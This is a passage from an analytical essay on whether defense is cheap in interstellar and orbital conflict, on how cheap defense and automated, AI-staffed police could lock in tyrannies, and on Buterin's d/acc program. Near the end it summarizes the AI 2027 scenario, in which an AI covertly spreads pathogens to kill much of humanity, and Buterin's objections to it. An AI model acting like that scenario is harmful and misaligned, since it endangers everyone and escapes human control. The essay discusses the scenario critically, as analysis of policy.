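Moving protects a habitat because the attacker's information is 5 million years old by the time the beam arrives. Light from the habitat takes 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, and the beam takes another 2.5 million to come back. If the habitat changes its speed slightly just after the attacker's last view of it, the attacker has to spread the beam over everywhere the habitat could have gone. The table ignores gravity, which would bend the habitat's path.

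| Change in speed | Radius of the region after 5 million years | Brightness of a 10³⁵-watt beam spread over it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 meter per second | 0.017 light years | 940 times sunlight on Earth |
| 10 meters per second | 0.17 light years | 9 times |
| 100 meters per second | 1.7 light years | A tenth |
| 1 kilometer per second | 17 light years | A thousandth |

A habitat whose engine exhaust leaves at 1 percent of the speed of light uses about 0.03 percent of its mass to change its velocity by 1 kilometer per second. The attacker could instead sweep a narrow beam through the region and hit some habitats by luck, but this would deliver no more energy on average. Millidge also suggests sheltering behind a black hole. The critique rightly objects that a black hole bends passing light inward, so the space directly behind it can be brighter than its surroundings.

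### Projectiles and the cost of deflecting them

A projectile can track its target and steer toward it as it approaches, so the target can't escape just by changing course. But the attacker has to supply the energy to accelerate the projectile's mass, and each kilogram launched at 90 percent of the speed of light takes as much energy as a 28-megaton bomb releases.

A defender that sees the launch also gets a warning of about 278,000 years if the projectile travels at 90 percent of the speed of light, slightly more than the 250,000 Millidge gives. At 99 percent, the warning is about 25,000 years. But an attacker might hide the launch among its other industry, and a defender that first sees the projectile 1,000 light years away has 111 years at the lower speed and 10 at the higher. Millidge therefore wants a network of sensors reaching far outside the galaxy.

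The defense that takes the least energy is to push the projectile sideways with lasers so that it misses. According to the critique, this is difficult because giving a million-tonne projectile a sideways speed of 25 meters per second would take about 10²⁰ joules. That estimate is probably much too high. Even if it is right, launching the same projectile at 90 percent of the speed of light takes more than a million times as much energy.

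A laser 1,000 kilometers wide could focus its light on such a projectile, about 60 meters across, at 170 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. The projectile would then be 26 hours from its target, and a sideways push of 25 meters per second would make it miss by more than 2,000 kilometers. But a projectile this fast follows closely behind the light that reveals it, so if the only telescope is at the target, the defender has to spot the projectile 19 times farther out to hit it at that distance.

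The projectile can steer back on course, so the defender also has to blind it or make it run out of fuel. Attackers could send decoys or split each projectile into thousands of pieces near the end of its flight. This doesn't give them an energy advantage, because every decoy has to travel as fast as the real projectile. But it could still overwhelm a defender with too few lasers to aim at everything at once.

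### Landing and copying

Lasers and projectiles only destroy things, so an attacker that wants to gain a galaxy has to slow down and land there. A ship that brakes from half the speed of light, using exhaust at a tenth of the speed of light, needs to weigh 243 tonnes at the start of braking for every tonne that arrives. Magnetic sails, which brake by dragging against thin gas, would remove the need for most of that fuel.

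Millidge says that braking would act as a beacon in either case. That seems right for a large fleet, but a small ship would be fairly dim. A 1,000-tonne ship that took 1,000 years to brake from half the speed of light would give off about 440 gigawatts, close to the average electricity use of the United States. From 1,000 light years away, a telescope as wide as the Earth would catch about 250,000 photons from it per second. The telescope could detect the ship, but only if it was pointed in the right direction. A one-tonne probe would be a thousand times dimmer.

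Small probes are therefore the better invaders. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* treats self-replicating probes as the only weapon that could sterilize a whole galaxy from outside. If a million of them arrived and each made ten copies every 5,000 years, there would be 10¹⁷ after 55,000 years. The paper concludes that a defender must intercept every probe, since a single survivor could restart the swarm.

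That would be true in an empty galaxy, but in a settled one somebody already owns the asteroids, and a probe needs centuries to make its first copy. If a defender destroys more than nine in ten probes before they finish copying themselves, the number of probes will shrink, as an epidemic does when each patient infects fewer than one other person. Millidge expects defenders to keep fleets inside the galaxy for this purpose.

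Copying errors may also ruin the probes as weapons. If one copy in a thousand contains an error, only 37 percent of probes will match the original design after 1,000 generations. A probe that lost its instructions to sterilize planets, but could still copy itself, would save time and materials, so it would outbreed the others. Selection among the probes would then favor expansion over aggression.

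### The price of being hard to hit

Deflecting a projectile takes little energy, but being ready for a surprise attack takes much more. The defender has to give up large structures around stars, which can't dodge, and scatter the computers that run its largest minds, so the parts of each mind take longer to communicate. In a comment on a talk by Carlsmith, one reader called this a major argument against defense dominance, because if the most efficient structures are easy to destroy, defense requires giving them up.

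Nobody knows how much output a civilization would lose by scattering. Fuel may be a small part of the loss, since lifting hydrogen off the Sun takes only about a three-thousandth of the energy that fusing it releases. Time is a bigger problem. Dismantling the Sun would take roughly 30 million years even with all of its light, and the builders would be exposed until they finished. A civilization that gave up 30 percent of its output to scatter would be like a village that spends 30 of its 100 tonnes on guards every year, whether or not any raiders come. A civilization that hadn't seen an attack for ten million years might be tempted to move back to its stars.

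Young civilizations haven't made any of these sacrifices yet. *Colder War* lists the conditions that made a first strike tempting early in the Cold War: the attacker could strike everywhere at once, each blow was devastating, and the victim could neither block the attack nor see it coming in time. All of these would apply to a laser attack on a civilization that lives on planets. But the attacker would have to wait five million years to learn whether the attack had worked, and any habitats it missed could retaliate.

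Wiblin concludes that people on Earth are about as exposed as anyone could be. He also notes that nobody has destroyed the Earth in the past billion years, so an attack in the next thousand years seems very unlikely. He thinks people could put backups of their civilization on unpredictable orbits around the Sun within that time.

### When the sides are unequal

The critique calls Millidge's result circular because he assumes two equal sides. This is only partly fair, since which side owns more galaxies affects whether the war is worth fighting but not the energy needed to launch or deflect a projectile.

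Suppose each unit of defense offsets a thousand units of attack, and a galaxy devotes 1 percent of its output to defense. An attacker then needs the output of ten galaxies to match it. If the war lasts a million years and the winner keeps the galaxy for billions, the conquest could be worthwhile for an empire of a hundred galaxies. But if the defender raises its share to half its output, the attacker needs the output of 500 galaxies. So a large defensive advantage protects a lone galaxy against most empires, but only if the galaxy notices the attack in time to build up its defense.

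Millidge also leaves out alliances, persuasion and hacking. He expects mature defenders to resist hacking because cryptography strongly favors them. If he's wrong about that, much of the argument from distance fails, because sending a message to another galaxy takes almost no energy.

### How confident to be, and vacuum decay

In *Can goodness compete?* (2025), Carlsmith said that people often tell him they are confident that space warfare is defense-dominant, and that their confidence surprises him. The reader who raised the problem of soft targets was less certain and put the chance at about 80 percent, mainly because attacking across great distances takes more resources. On this view, letting locust-like groups compete freely would lose about 20 percent of the future's expected value. The estimate is one person's judgment, and no calculation supports it.

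It also excludes the worst case, vacuum decay. Physicists think empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If it isn't, a bubble of lower-energy space could form and spread at nearly the speed of light, destroying everything in its path. Nobody would see the bubble coming, and scattered habitats would be no safer than planets.

The same commenter, relying on what better-informed people had said, guessed a 40 percent chance that someone could cause vacuum decay deliberately. Little public evidence supports that number. Cosmic rays collide at higher energies than any particle accelerator reaches and haven't triggered vacuum decay, so causing it would take something more unusual than a high-energy collision.

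Another commenter objected that nobody can believe in both vacuum decay and defense dominance. The first commenter replied that defense dominance meant only that owners can easily keep resources from others, and vacuum decay gives nobody any resources. If the two estimates are independent, there is a 48 percent chance that owners can hold what they have and that nobody can destroy everything through vacuum decay.

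An actor who controlled very little could use vacuum decay to ruin everyone, so preventing it would take policing almost everywhere. Other chain reactions would do less damage. Adding matter to a suitable dead star could make it explode, but the explosion would sterilize planets only within about 50 light years, and the attacker would already have to be there.

### Shorter distances

Most of the defender's advantage comes from distance, so it shrinks when the two sides are closer together.

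| Distance between the two sides | Age of the attacker's information when a laser hits | Longest warning of a projectile at 90 percent of the speed of light | Array needed for a 300-kilometer radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 light years | 20 years | 1.1 years | 390 kilometers |
| 50,000 light years | 100,000 years | 5,600 years | 1.9 million kilometers |
| 2.5 million light years | 5 million years | 278,000 years | 96 million kilometers |

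The arrays Millidge described would therefore work well between neighboring stars. Dodging also uses up a habitat's mass faster at that range. A habitat hiding from Andromeda might change its speed by 1 kilometer per second once every million years, and would use up about two-thirds of its mass in three billion years. One hiding from a star ten light years away would have to make the same change about every four years, and would use up as much in 12,000 years.

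Millidge thinks offense and defense are much more evenly matched at this scale, with the defender keeping a small advantage. He expects short wars where two groups of settlers reach a galaxy at about the same time, before anyone has built the defenses that make mature galaxies safe.

In Earth orbit, the distances are only hundreds or thousands of kilometers, and military writers disagree about whether offense or defense has the advantage. Those who think offense does argue that a satellite has nowhere to hide, no fortifications and no supply base nearby. Inkstick's *With Starlink, Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* argues that networks of thousands of satellites are shifting the balance decisively toward defense. Major Bradley Townsend (2018), in *Space*, warns that beliefs about which has the advantage can reinforce themselves, because they shape doctrine and, through it, which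 weapons the military buys.

Both sides of this dispute may be right about different satellites. If an interceptor costs 10 million dollars, it is a cheap way to destroy a spy satellite worth a billion but an expensive way to destroy a small communications satellite worth 2 million. Large networks of small satellites thus protect their owners much as scattered habitats would. They offer less protection against jamming, which blocks signals without destroying anything. In CSIS's discussion *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?*, one speaker said that nearly every country with weapons against satellites can wage some electronic warfare, while far fewer have the more aggressive weapons.

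A nuclear explosion in orbit could damage many satellites at once, however small and numerous they are. Radiation from an American test in 1962 disabled several satellites over the following months. An attacker that depended on its own satellites would lose them too, but one with few satellites would have much less to lose.

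## Whether cheap defense protects good values or whoever is already in place

Even if defense is cheap in every domain, the argument still needs premise 6, that the survivors are better than whoever would otherwise have won. Defenses stop attackers whatever the defenders value, so they would protect a slave plantation or a paperclip maximizer just as they would a monastery.

Japan's isolation between about 1640 and 1853 had both good and bad results. The sea made the country hard to invade, as the Mongols had found in 1274 and 1281, and its rulers, the shoguns, kept most foreigners out. Japan had two centuries with almost no war. It also gave up guns almost completely, until an American fleet arrived in 1853 and the government began to rearm, according to Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). But no foreign power stopped the shoguns from hunting down Christians,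 killing some 30,000 rebels in 1638, or making it punishable by death to leave the country.

### What safety allows

The hopeful argument is that cheap defense protects variety. If nobody can conquer them, weak societies can survive next to strong ones and try their own laws, schools and religions. A failed experiment mostly harms the people who tried it, and neighbors can copy the successes. Governments also lose some of their reasons to be ruthless. A council that expects raiders every spring can justify conscription, secrecy and harsh punishment for dissent. These are harder to justify when a guard fed on a fiftieth of the harvest stops every raid. Dissenters who leave can be safe with only a small place of their own.

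Cheap defense can protect a government that abuses people who can't leave. The Khmer Rouge killed or starved well over a million of Cambodia's roughly 8 million people in less than four years. Vietnam invaded in December 1978 and took the capital in two weeks. Its main reason was that the Khmer Rouge had been attacking across the border, and it installed a government that suited it, but the mass killing stopped. If cheap defense had let the Khmer Rouge repel the invasion, they could have continued the killing.

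Secure rulers also have less reason to correct their mistakes. Prussia began to abolish serfdom in 1807, a year after Napoleon destroyed its army, and Russia freed its serfs in 1861, five years after losing the Crimean War. Both governments had other reasons for reform, but defeat made it urgent.

If first claims to star systems become permanent, the way people divide the stars matters a great deal. The philosopher William MacAskill considers several methods in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Letting people keep what they reach would favor whoever was most powerful at the time, and an auction would favor whoever was richest. A committee could try to divide the stars fairly but might get the principles wrong. MacAskill leaves open whether a balance of power frozen like this would be good or bad.

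### Keeping out neighbors and keeping down subjects

So far, cheap defense has mostly meant that one community can keep out another. Each community also has an internal balance between rulers and the people they rule. The word "defense" is confusing there because it can describe both a ruler holding the palace against a crowd and a family protecting its home from the ruler's police. It is clearer to compare what a government must spend to stay in control with what its people must spend to remove it.

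The balance between states and the balance between a state and its own people can move in opposite directions, as they did in seventeenth-century France. After 1598, the crown let French Protestants keep garrisons in dozens of fortified towns. Louis XIII starved La Rochelle, the strongest of them, into surrender in 1628 and took away the Protestants' right to the others a year later. His successor, Louis XIV, built new fortresses along the frontiers. France became harder to invade while its Protestants became easier to coerce, and in 1685 Louis outlawed their worship. About 200,000 fled, many to the Dutch Republic, which also had strong defenses and had survived his invasion in 1672 partly by flooding its land.

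The armies that invaded Iraq in 2003 took Baghdad in about three weeks, then spent years failing to control a population that had rifles and roadside bombs.

Distance in space might help rulers by keeping invaders out and making it hard for inhabitants to leave. *Essay on the Causes and Consequences of Extraterrestrial Tyranny* argues that tyranny will emerge in space partly because its harshness and size encourage isolation and self-sufficiency. Waller (2024) asks which kind of authoritarian government is most likely in space settlements, leaving aside whether they would become authoritarian. Both have to rely on evidence from earlier settlements on Earth. Still, someone who controlled a habitat's air supply could plausibly control its inhabitants.

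### Guards that can't refuse

Rulers have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. In October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany, and the security forces let them pass. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. Earlier that year, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, but the government found other officers who would.

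Automated police and soldiers could remove this check. Finnveden and colleagues distinguish rebellions that succeed because the government's supporters join in or stand aside from those that succeed even though its supporters stay loyal. Replacing the supporters with AI systems that share the ruler's goals would prevent the first kind, and a large enough advantage in force would prevent the second.

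Watching people could also become much cheaper. East Germany's secret police employed about 91,000 people, or one for every 180 citizens. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that renting hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost 10 dollars an hour in 2022. If an AI as capable as a human guard could run on it, watching one person constantly would have cost about 88,000 dollars a year, far more than most people earn. But they report that computing has become 6 to 300 times cheaper per decade, and a decade at those rates would cut the yearly cost to between 290 and 14,600 dollars. They also doubt that a government would need to watch everyone constantly.

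AI's effect on defense between states is less clear. Drones have helped Ukraine hold its front, but they have also helped Russia attack. Moscow's police have used facial recognition cameras in the metro to detain people on their way to protests. These technologies may therefore help a government both resist invasion and control its own people within the same decade.

Cheap machines sometimes help rebels. Armed groups in Myanmar used small drones in 2023 to drive the army out of many towns. The army then bought its own drones and jammers and recaptured some of the towns. Governments can usually buy more machines than rebels can, and they often control the networks the machines depend on.

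Automated forces could also protect people from their rulers. MacAskill describes AI systems built to enforce a constitution, with copies in many places and the original version kept to check whether later versions still follow the constitution. The same systems could enforce a ban on coups and torture or a ban on opposition parties.

### How a regime could become permanent

Lock-in is a state in which one distribution of power or values becomes practically permanent. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would make it feasible to preserve a detailed set of values, and an institution devoted to them, for millions of years and perhaps trillions. They list four reasons governments have changed in the past: foreign intervention, the aging and death of leaders, new technologies that favor new values, and rebellion. Of these, cheap defense removes only foreign invasion. AI could weaken the rest,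 because AI systems don't age and an institution that controls enough loyal systems has little to fear from rebellion or new technologies.

To keep values from drifting, an institution could ask several copies of an AI system to make each decision and follow the majority. If each copy independently had a 1 percent chance of having drifted, the majority of five would be wrong about once in 100,000 decisions. But five copies that all learned the same misleading lesson would make the same mistake, so the institution would also have to restart some copies from an earlier state and compare their answers.

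These claims are about what would be feasible. They assume engineers can give AI systems the goals they intend, which nobody can yet do reliably. Finnveden and colleagues also acknowledge that almost nobody may want an institution they couldn't later change.

Their argument doesn't rely on cheap defense, because they assume that an institution already dominates the world. The one exception is a meeting with aliens, where territories could stay locked in if nobody could threaten land that someone already held. But cheap defense would make dominance unnecessary, since a ruler who could keep out neighbors and suppress rebels could make one province's values permanent without conquering anything else. MacAskill makes a similar point about a country that keeps a stable share of world power.

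MacAskill adds in a footnote that cheap defense isn't enough for lock-in, because ideas can spread even if no territory changes hands. A regime also needs to stay in power at home, and he suggests it could do this in stages, with leaders who are secure for 10 years using that time to become secure for the next 20, then for the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Whether a regime can last forever depends on how fast its risk of losing power falls. Suppose it has a 10 percent chance of losing power in the first 10 years. If it has the same chance in the next 20 years, the next 40 and so on, its chance of lasting through ten such periods, about 10,000 years, is 35 percent, and it will eventually fall. If the chance halves with each period, to 5 percent and then 2.5, the regime has an 81 percent chance of never falling. To have a chance of lasting forever, a regime needs its yearly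 risk to shrink faster than one divided by the time elapsed.

### Competition among secure owners

Once nobody can take anything by force and every star has an owner, growing faster no longer brings more territory. Owners can still sell territory, though. If impatient owners sell 1 percent of what remains each century, they will have 37 percent of their original territory after 10,000 years and 5 percent after 30,000. Selection would then favor patient societies, whether they are kind or cruel.

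People can also leave. Roughly three million left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. Emigration helps those who get out, and a government that wants workers may treat them better so that they stay. But the ruler keeps the land, and MacAskill points out that future rulers could design new inhabitants who approve of them. He thinks the population of a future dictatorship would more likely support its leader than secretly hate him.

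Persuasion can reach places that armies can't. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people elsewhere were visibly richer and happier. A good example can therefore spread without conquest, but so can a bad one that looks attractive. Rulers could block foreign messages, or allow them and rely on guards who stay loyal whatever they hear.

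Values also drift inside each society, and drift favors values that are hard to undo, because a society that adopts irreversible rules can't become open to change again. If each open society had a 1 percent chance per century of permanently locking in its values, about 37 percent would still be open after 10,000 years. The others might have locked in good values, but nothing in this process makes that likely.

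### The same defenses in two worlds

Suppose defense is equally cheap in two worlds. In one, a hundred independent owners hold equal shares, and in the other, a single owner holds everything. Each owner has a 5 percent chance of being cruel.

| | A hundred owners | One owner |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of the world under cruel rule | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that at least one place is under cruel rule | 99% | 5% |
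| Chance that every place is | Almost none | 5% |
| Other owners who might take in refugees | About 95 | None |

Having many owners doesn't lower the average cruelty in this example, and someone who thinks even one cruel society is intolerable might prefer the single owner. But the hundred owners can trade, learn from each other and take in refugees. They also need to be independent. If all of them handed their government to copies of the same flawed AI system, they would face the same risks as a single owner.

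The 5 percent figure is probably too low for the single owner. MacAskill thinks that people who seize control of the world are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. If their chance of being cruel were 20 percent, the average share under cruel rule would rise to 20 percent.

Cheap defense preserves variety in the first world. In the second there are no neighbors to keep out, so it would matter only if a group escaped and settled somewhere else. The owner could never retake that settlement, which is a reason to stop people from leaving, but the settlement couldn't threaten the owner either. Finnveden and colleagues expect a dominant institution to ban unauthorized space travel because escapees might build a rival civilization, but cheap defense would make such a rival less dangerous.

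The second world might come about before defense becomes cheap. The forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* describes three chances for one actor to take control: of the Earth through AI or self-replicating machines, of the solar system through collectors around the Sun, and of the galaxy through early settlement. The distances between stars offer no protection against the first two. MacAskill expects that very rapid progress in AI would leave one country or alliance far more powerful than the rest. Cheap defense in space can therefore preserve many ways of life only if several independent groups survive that period on Earth.

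### When cheap defense does better than conquest

A simple model can compare a world where conquest is possible with one where it isn't. Suppose there are many societies of equal size, each either free or a tyranny. Every century, 2 percent of free societies fall to a tyrant from within, and the people of 6 percent of tyrannies free themselves. Where conquest is possible, it frees another 1 percent of tyrannies and turns another 1 percent of free societies into tyrannies each century. In the long run, the share of societies that are free equals the rate at which tyrannies become free divided by the sum of that rate and the rate at which free societies fall.

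| What happens within societies | Long-run share free, with conquest | Long-run share free, with cheap defense |
|---|---|---|
| 6% of tyrannies become free and 2% of free societies fall | 70% | 75% |
| Automated police reduce the 6% to 0.5% | 33% | 20% |
| Tyrannies and free societies both become permanent unless someone conquers them | 50% | The same as at the start |

Cheap defense raises the share of free societies only if the ratio of gaining freedom to losing it is higher for internal change than for conquest. In the first row, societies free themselves three times as often as they lose their freedom from within, while conquest frees societies as often as it ends their freedom. In the second row, automated police have made escape from tyranny so rare that even indiscriminate conquest would leave more people free.

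The comparison also depends on who usually wins wars. If conquest freed four tyrannies for every free society it destroyed, it would do slightly better than cheap defense even in the first row, by 77 percent to 75 percent. The model leaves out war deaths, which are a strong reason to prefer cheap defense when the shares are close. Nobody has measured these rates well enough to know which row the future will resemble.

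Besides strong borders, the hopeful reading therefore requires many owners with different values when the borders become secure, people who can still remove their rulers, and somewhere for refugees to go. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* treats preventing autocracy as a key way to keep options open. Its first approach is to stop democracies from turning autocratic, which lowers the 2 percent figure in the model.

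The last row is the hardest to judge. If free governments use AI to make coups impossible and tyrants use it to make revolutions impossible, cheap defense would keep the share of free societies where it was when both succeeded, whether that was 80 percent or 10 percent.

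## Defensive accelerationism

Castles and bastioned fortresses made defense easier mainly for lords and kings. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants engineers to build defenses that individuals and small communities can own. He introduced this program, which he called d/acc, in his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. The name plays on e/acc, or effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology in general to advance as fast as possible.

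The "d" can stand for defense, decentralization, democracy or differential, which here means speeding up some technologies more than others. Buterin's second essay, *d/acc* (2025), explains the combination by considering what happens when each part is missing. Builders who decentralize everything but ignore defense risk a catastrophe, or a strongman who offers protection and then stays in power. Governments that centralize defense may become the danger themselves. The essay also makes an argument from selection, that communities that refuse new technology fall behind whoever quietly keeps developing it.

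Buterin divides defensive technology into four areas:

| Area | What it protects against | Some of his examples |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale physical | Attack and broken supply chains | Missile defense, satellite internet, solar panels and batteries |
| Biological | Pathogens | Air filters, germicidal light, wastewater monitoring, vaccines that local laboratories can make |
| Cyber | Attacks where people easily agree who the attacker is | Secure chips in phones, isolated programs, zero-knowledge proofs |
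| Information | Scams and falsehoods, where people may disagree about who the attacker is | Community Notes, prediction markets, scam warnings |

A zero-knowledge proof lets people prove one fact, such as their citizenship, without revealing anything else. Community Notes, on the social network X, attaches a correction to a post when users who usually disagree rate the correction as helpful.

Buterin supports the link between defense and freedom with examples from geography. Mountains helped Switzerland keep a government that leaves much power to the cantons. They also protected the peoples of Zomia, the Southeast Asian highlands that James C. Scott described as a refuge from states. The open Eurasian steppe had the opposite effect. The examples fit the simulation by Turchin and colleagues, in which altitude stopped empires, but they are weak evidence that protected societies are freer. Afghanistan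 is mountainous too, and its government bars girls from secondary school. In the Swiss canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden, men kept women from voting on cantonal matters until a federal court overruled them in 1990.

### From Bostrom to a claim about selection

Nick Bostrom described a similar idea in 2002 under the name differential technological development. He advised slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. If science continues, someone will probably invent most of what is possible, so people have more influence over the order of inventions than over which ones eventually appear. For example, he wanted defenses against hostile nanotechnology to exist before many groups could use it to attack.

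In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink, Allan Dafoe, Anders Sandberg and two colleagues turned this into a principle for research funders and regulators. They distinguished defensive technologies from safety technologies, which make a dangerous technology less dangerous, and from substitutes, which replace it, as solar power can replace coal. They said the principle works only if someone can foresee a technology's effects and influence its timing, and that both are sometimes possible.

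Buterin credits this literature, but his version puts more emphasis on decentralization and less on slowing any technology down. It can change which strategies survive only if people predict which technologies favor defense, build them before attackers get too far ahead, and spread them widely enough that aggression no longer benefits the attacker.

### Predicting what will help defenders

The history of radar shows how hard it can be to predict whether a technology will help attackers or defenders. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that "the bomber will always get through". Three years later, the Air Ministry asked the engineer Robert Watson-Watt whether radio waves could disable aircraft. He answered that they couldn't, but that they could be used to detect aircraft. By 1940 radar was helping British fighters find German bombers, and by 1943 it was helping British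 bombers find German cities.

Buterin admits that people will misclassify some technologies and that a technology's role can change over time. Satellite internet, one of his examples, is hard to classify. Starlink kept Ukraine connected after the invasion, but Ukraine has also used it to guide attack drones. A technology can also help a defender without being decentralized. One company controls Starlink, and its owner, Elon Musk, refused a Ukrainian request for coverage near Crimea in 2022.

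Defensive research can also create dangers. Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* describes gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more contagious or deadly to prepare for pandemics. In 2011, two laboratories identified versions of a dangerous bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. Buterin suspects such research may have caused COVID-19, but scientists still disagree about the pandemic's origin.

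A technology's effect on the offense-defense balance is easiest to predict when it has almost no offensive use, as with air filters, food stores and proofs that a program has no flaws of a certain kind. Even these could help an attacker whose victims lacked them, so their effect depends partly on who has them. For example, a state with clean air everywhere would have less to fear from a pathogen it released.

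### Building it first, and paying for it

Buterin's 2023 essay argues that each generation of technology can repair the damage caused by the last if people make a deliberate effort. His examples include air pollution and the ozone layer. In 1974 chemists warned that certain chemicals could damage the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed to limit them. With a fast-spreading pathogen, there wouldn't be 13 years to respond, and if it killed enough people, nobody would be left to repair the damage.

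People who build defenses also need a reason to start early. A village that builds a wall gets most of the benefit, but someone who publishes a vaccine design can't charge the people it protects. Selection also acts on the builders, because a company that turns down profitable offensive work grows more slowly than one that accepts it, unless someone replaces the lost profit.

*d/acc* acknowledges that most of the leading projects in its areas are proprietary, and proposes new ways to fund open ones. One is quadratic funding, in which a central fund adds to private donations so that each project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. A hundred people who give $1 each bring a project $10,000, while one person who gives $100 brings it $100. The formula rewards broad support, but a donor can exploit it by posing as a hundred people. It also favors projects that campaign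 well over obscure but widely used software.

In Buterin's newer proposal, deep funding, jurors answer smaller questions, such as which of two pieces of software contributed more to a third. People are bad at judging overall value. In one study he cites, people offered about $80 whether it would save 2,000 birds or 200,000. Competing AI models answer the remaining questions, and the system gives more weight to the models that best match the jurors' answers.

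Some of the money for defensive technology has come from Buterin himself, and some from governments and investors who don't necessarily share his program:

| Funder | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Balvi, which Buterin set up after a cryptocurrency windfall in 2021 | About $100 million | Open research on airborne disease, including air testing, germicidal light and vaccines |
| Buterin, January 2026 | 16,384 ether, then worth about $45 million | Open and verifiable software and hardware, over several years |
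| Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency | £59 million | Mathematical guarantees about what AI systems will do |
| DARPA, August 2025 | $8.5 million for the top three teams | The contest for programs that find and repair software flaws |
| OpenAI and other investors, late 2025 | $30 million for Valthos and $15 million for Red Queen Bio | Companies that use AI for biological defense |

Entrepreneur First, which helps people start companies, has run a program for defensive technology. According to 80,000 Hours, founders could get a 12-week stipend and possibly a $250,000 investment.

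The DARPA contest has the clearest results. Its systems repaired most of the planted flaws they found, at an average cost of about $150 per task. Nobody seems to have measured whether any of these projects has reduced what attackers gain. The sums in the table total a little under $300 million, while OpenAI alone announced a funding round of up to $40 billion in March 2025. The smaller amount may be enough, since defensive tools can be much cheaper to build than the most advanced AI models, but the comparison gives little reason to expect that defensive tools will be ready first.

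### Spreading it far enough

How widely a defense must spread to deter attacks depends partly on whether attackers can see who lacks it. Suppose that in the earlier village example, some villages have walls that give a multiplier of 10, and the rest have no defensive advantage. If raiders must choose their effort before they can tell the villages apart, raiding becomes unprofitable once about 54 percent of villages have these walls. If raiders can see the walls from a distance, they attack only villages without them and gain about 27 tonnes per raid, however many other villages have walls, until no such targets remain.

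A defense against disease protects people who don't have it too, because it slows the whole epidemic. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin estimates that cleaner air could cut transmission fourfold, immediate warning of infection threefold, and a stronger immune response by a factor of 1.5. Together these make an eighteenfold reduction, enough to stop even measles. But that assumes everyone has all three. The table shows what happens if each measure reaches only a share of people or places, independently of the others:

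| Share that each measure reaches | New infections per case, for a disease that would cause 3 | For a disease that would cause 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.9 | 9.3 |
| 50% | 1.04 | 5.2 |
| 80% | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| 90% | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 100% | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Slightly more than half the population would be enough to stop the milder disease, but stopping one like measles would take about 97 percent. Rich countries might reach the lower threshold and still be vulnerable to a disease like measles.

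The speed of a defense also matters. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025) found that reposts of misleading posts on X fell by nearly half in the two days after a community note appeared. Over the whole life of a post, the reduction was only about a tenth, because most reposts happened before the note appeared.

Decentralization also takes continuing effort. To keep any one program from running most of the network, Ethereum's developers reduced the share of the largest, Prysm, from over 70 percent to under 45. Buterin says this took deliberate pressure because markets often drift toward monopoly. Since then he has made concentration of power his main subject. According to CoinMarketCap's *Vitalik Buterin Calls for Decentralization To Prevent Power Concentration*, his December 30, 2025 essay "Balance of Power" recommends spreading technology to prevent it. ForkLog reports that he wants every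 serious project to have a decentralization model as well as a business model. Builders who adopt one will give up control of what they build, while many of their competitors will keep it.

### If AI moves too fast

One criticism of Buterin's first essay, in 2023, was that if AI systems far more capable than people are only a few years away, speeding up good technology won't be enough, and someone has to slow down the dangerous kind. Buterin found this criticism especially compelling. The first essay had no specific plan for slowing dangerous technology, so his second essay proposed two.

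The first is legal liability, mainly for people who use AI but also for the companies that offer or develop it. Buterin also suggests making owners liable when an AI system takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. Suppose an attack through a hospital's computers would cost the hospital 1 million dollars and do 10 million dollars of harm to other people. Better security costs 60,000 dollars a year and cuts the yearly risk from 2 percent to 1 percent. If the hospital counts only its own losses, the security saves it an average of 10,000 dollars a year, so it has no financial reason to buy it. If it is also liable for the harm to others, the security saves it an average of 110,000 dollars a year, which is more than the security costs.

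Liability could speed up both the building and the spread of defenses without a central plan. But it works poorly for the worst disasters, because a hospital that caused a pandemic could never pay for the damage. It also wouldn't restrain armed forces, which Buterin considers the most likely source of a catastrophe from superintelligent AI.

His second proposal, for use if liability isn't enough, is a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies, at least one without military ties, all signed an approval every week. The approval would cover every chip or none, so no government could exempt its own machines. If the stock of AI chips doubled every eight months, a 90 percent cut would return it to its level 27 months earlier, and a 99 percent cut to its level 53 months earlier. Software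 would keep improving, though, and the approval requirement would work only on chips built to enforce it.

The proposal addresses the complaint that d/acc slows no one down, but it gives a small group great power. Any one of the three bodies could shut down most of the world's AI by refusing to sign, so a government that controlled one could demand concessions from everyone else. Buterin calls both measures temporary, because he expects that whatever a supercomputer can do, a laptop can do about five years later. The pause would have to last long enough for the defenses to spread.

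### One AI far ahead of the rest

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, describes a future in which d/acc would fail. In one of its endings, an AI system quietly infects most of the world with a dozen pathogens in 2030, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the attacker enormous new powers while everyone else's defenses hardly improve. If the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, he argues, the second strongest can fit buildings with filters and sensors. An AI that already had a lot to lose might also be deterred from attacking if the attack would probably fail in part.

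His defenses depend on three conditions. Local authorities that the strongest AI doesn't control have to run physical security, that AI must not be able to hack all of them at once, and it must not persuade people that they need no protection. He thinks software makers could meet the second condition by using AI to find flaws in their software before release. For the third, he wants people, starting with officials, to have AI advisers that are loyal to them.

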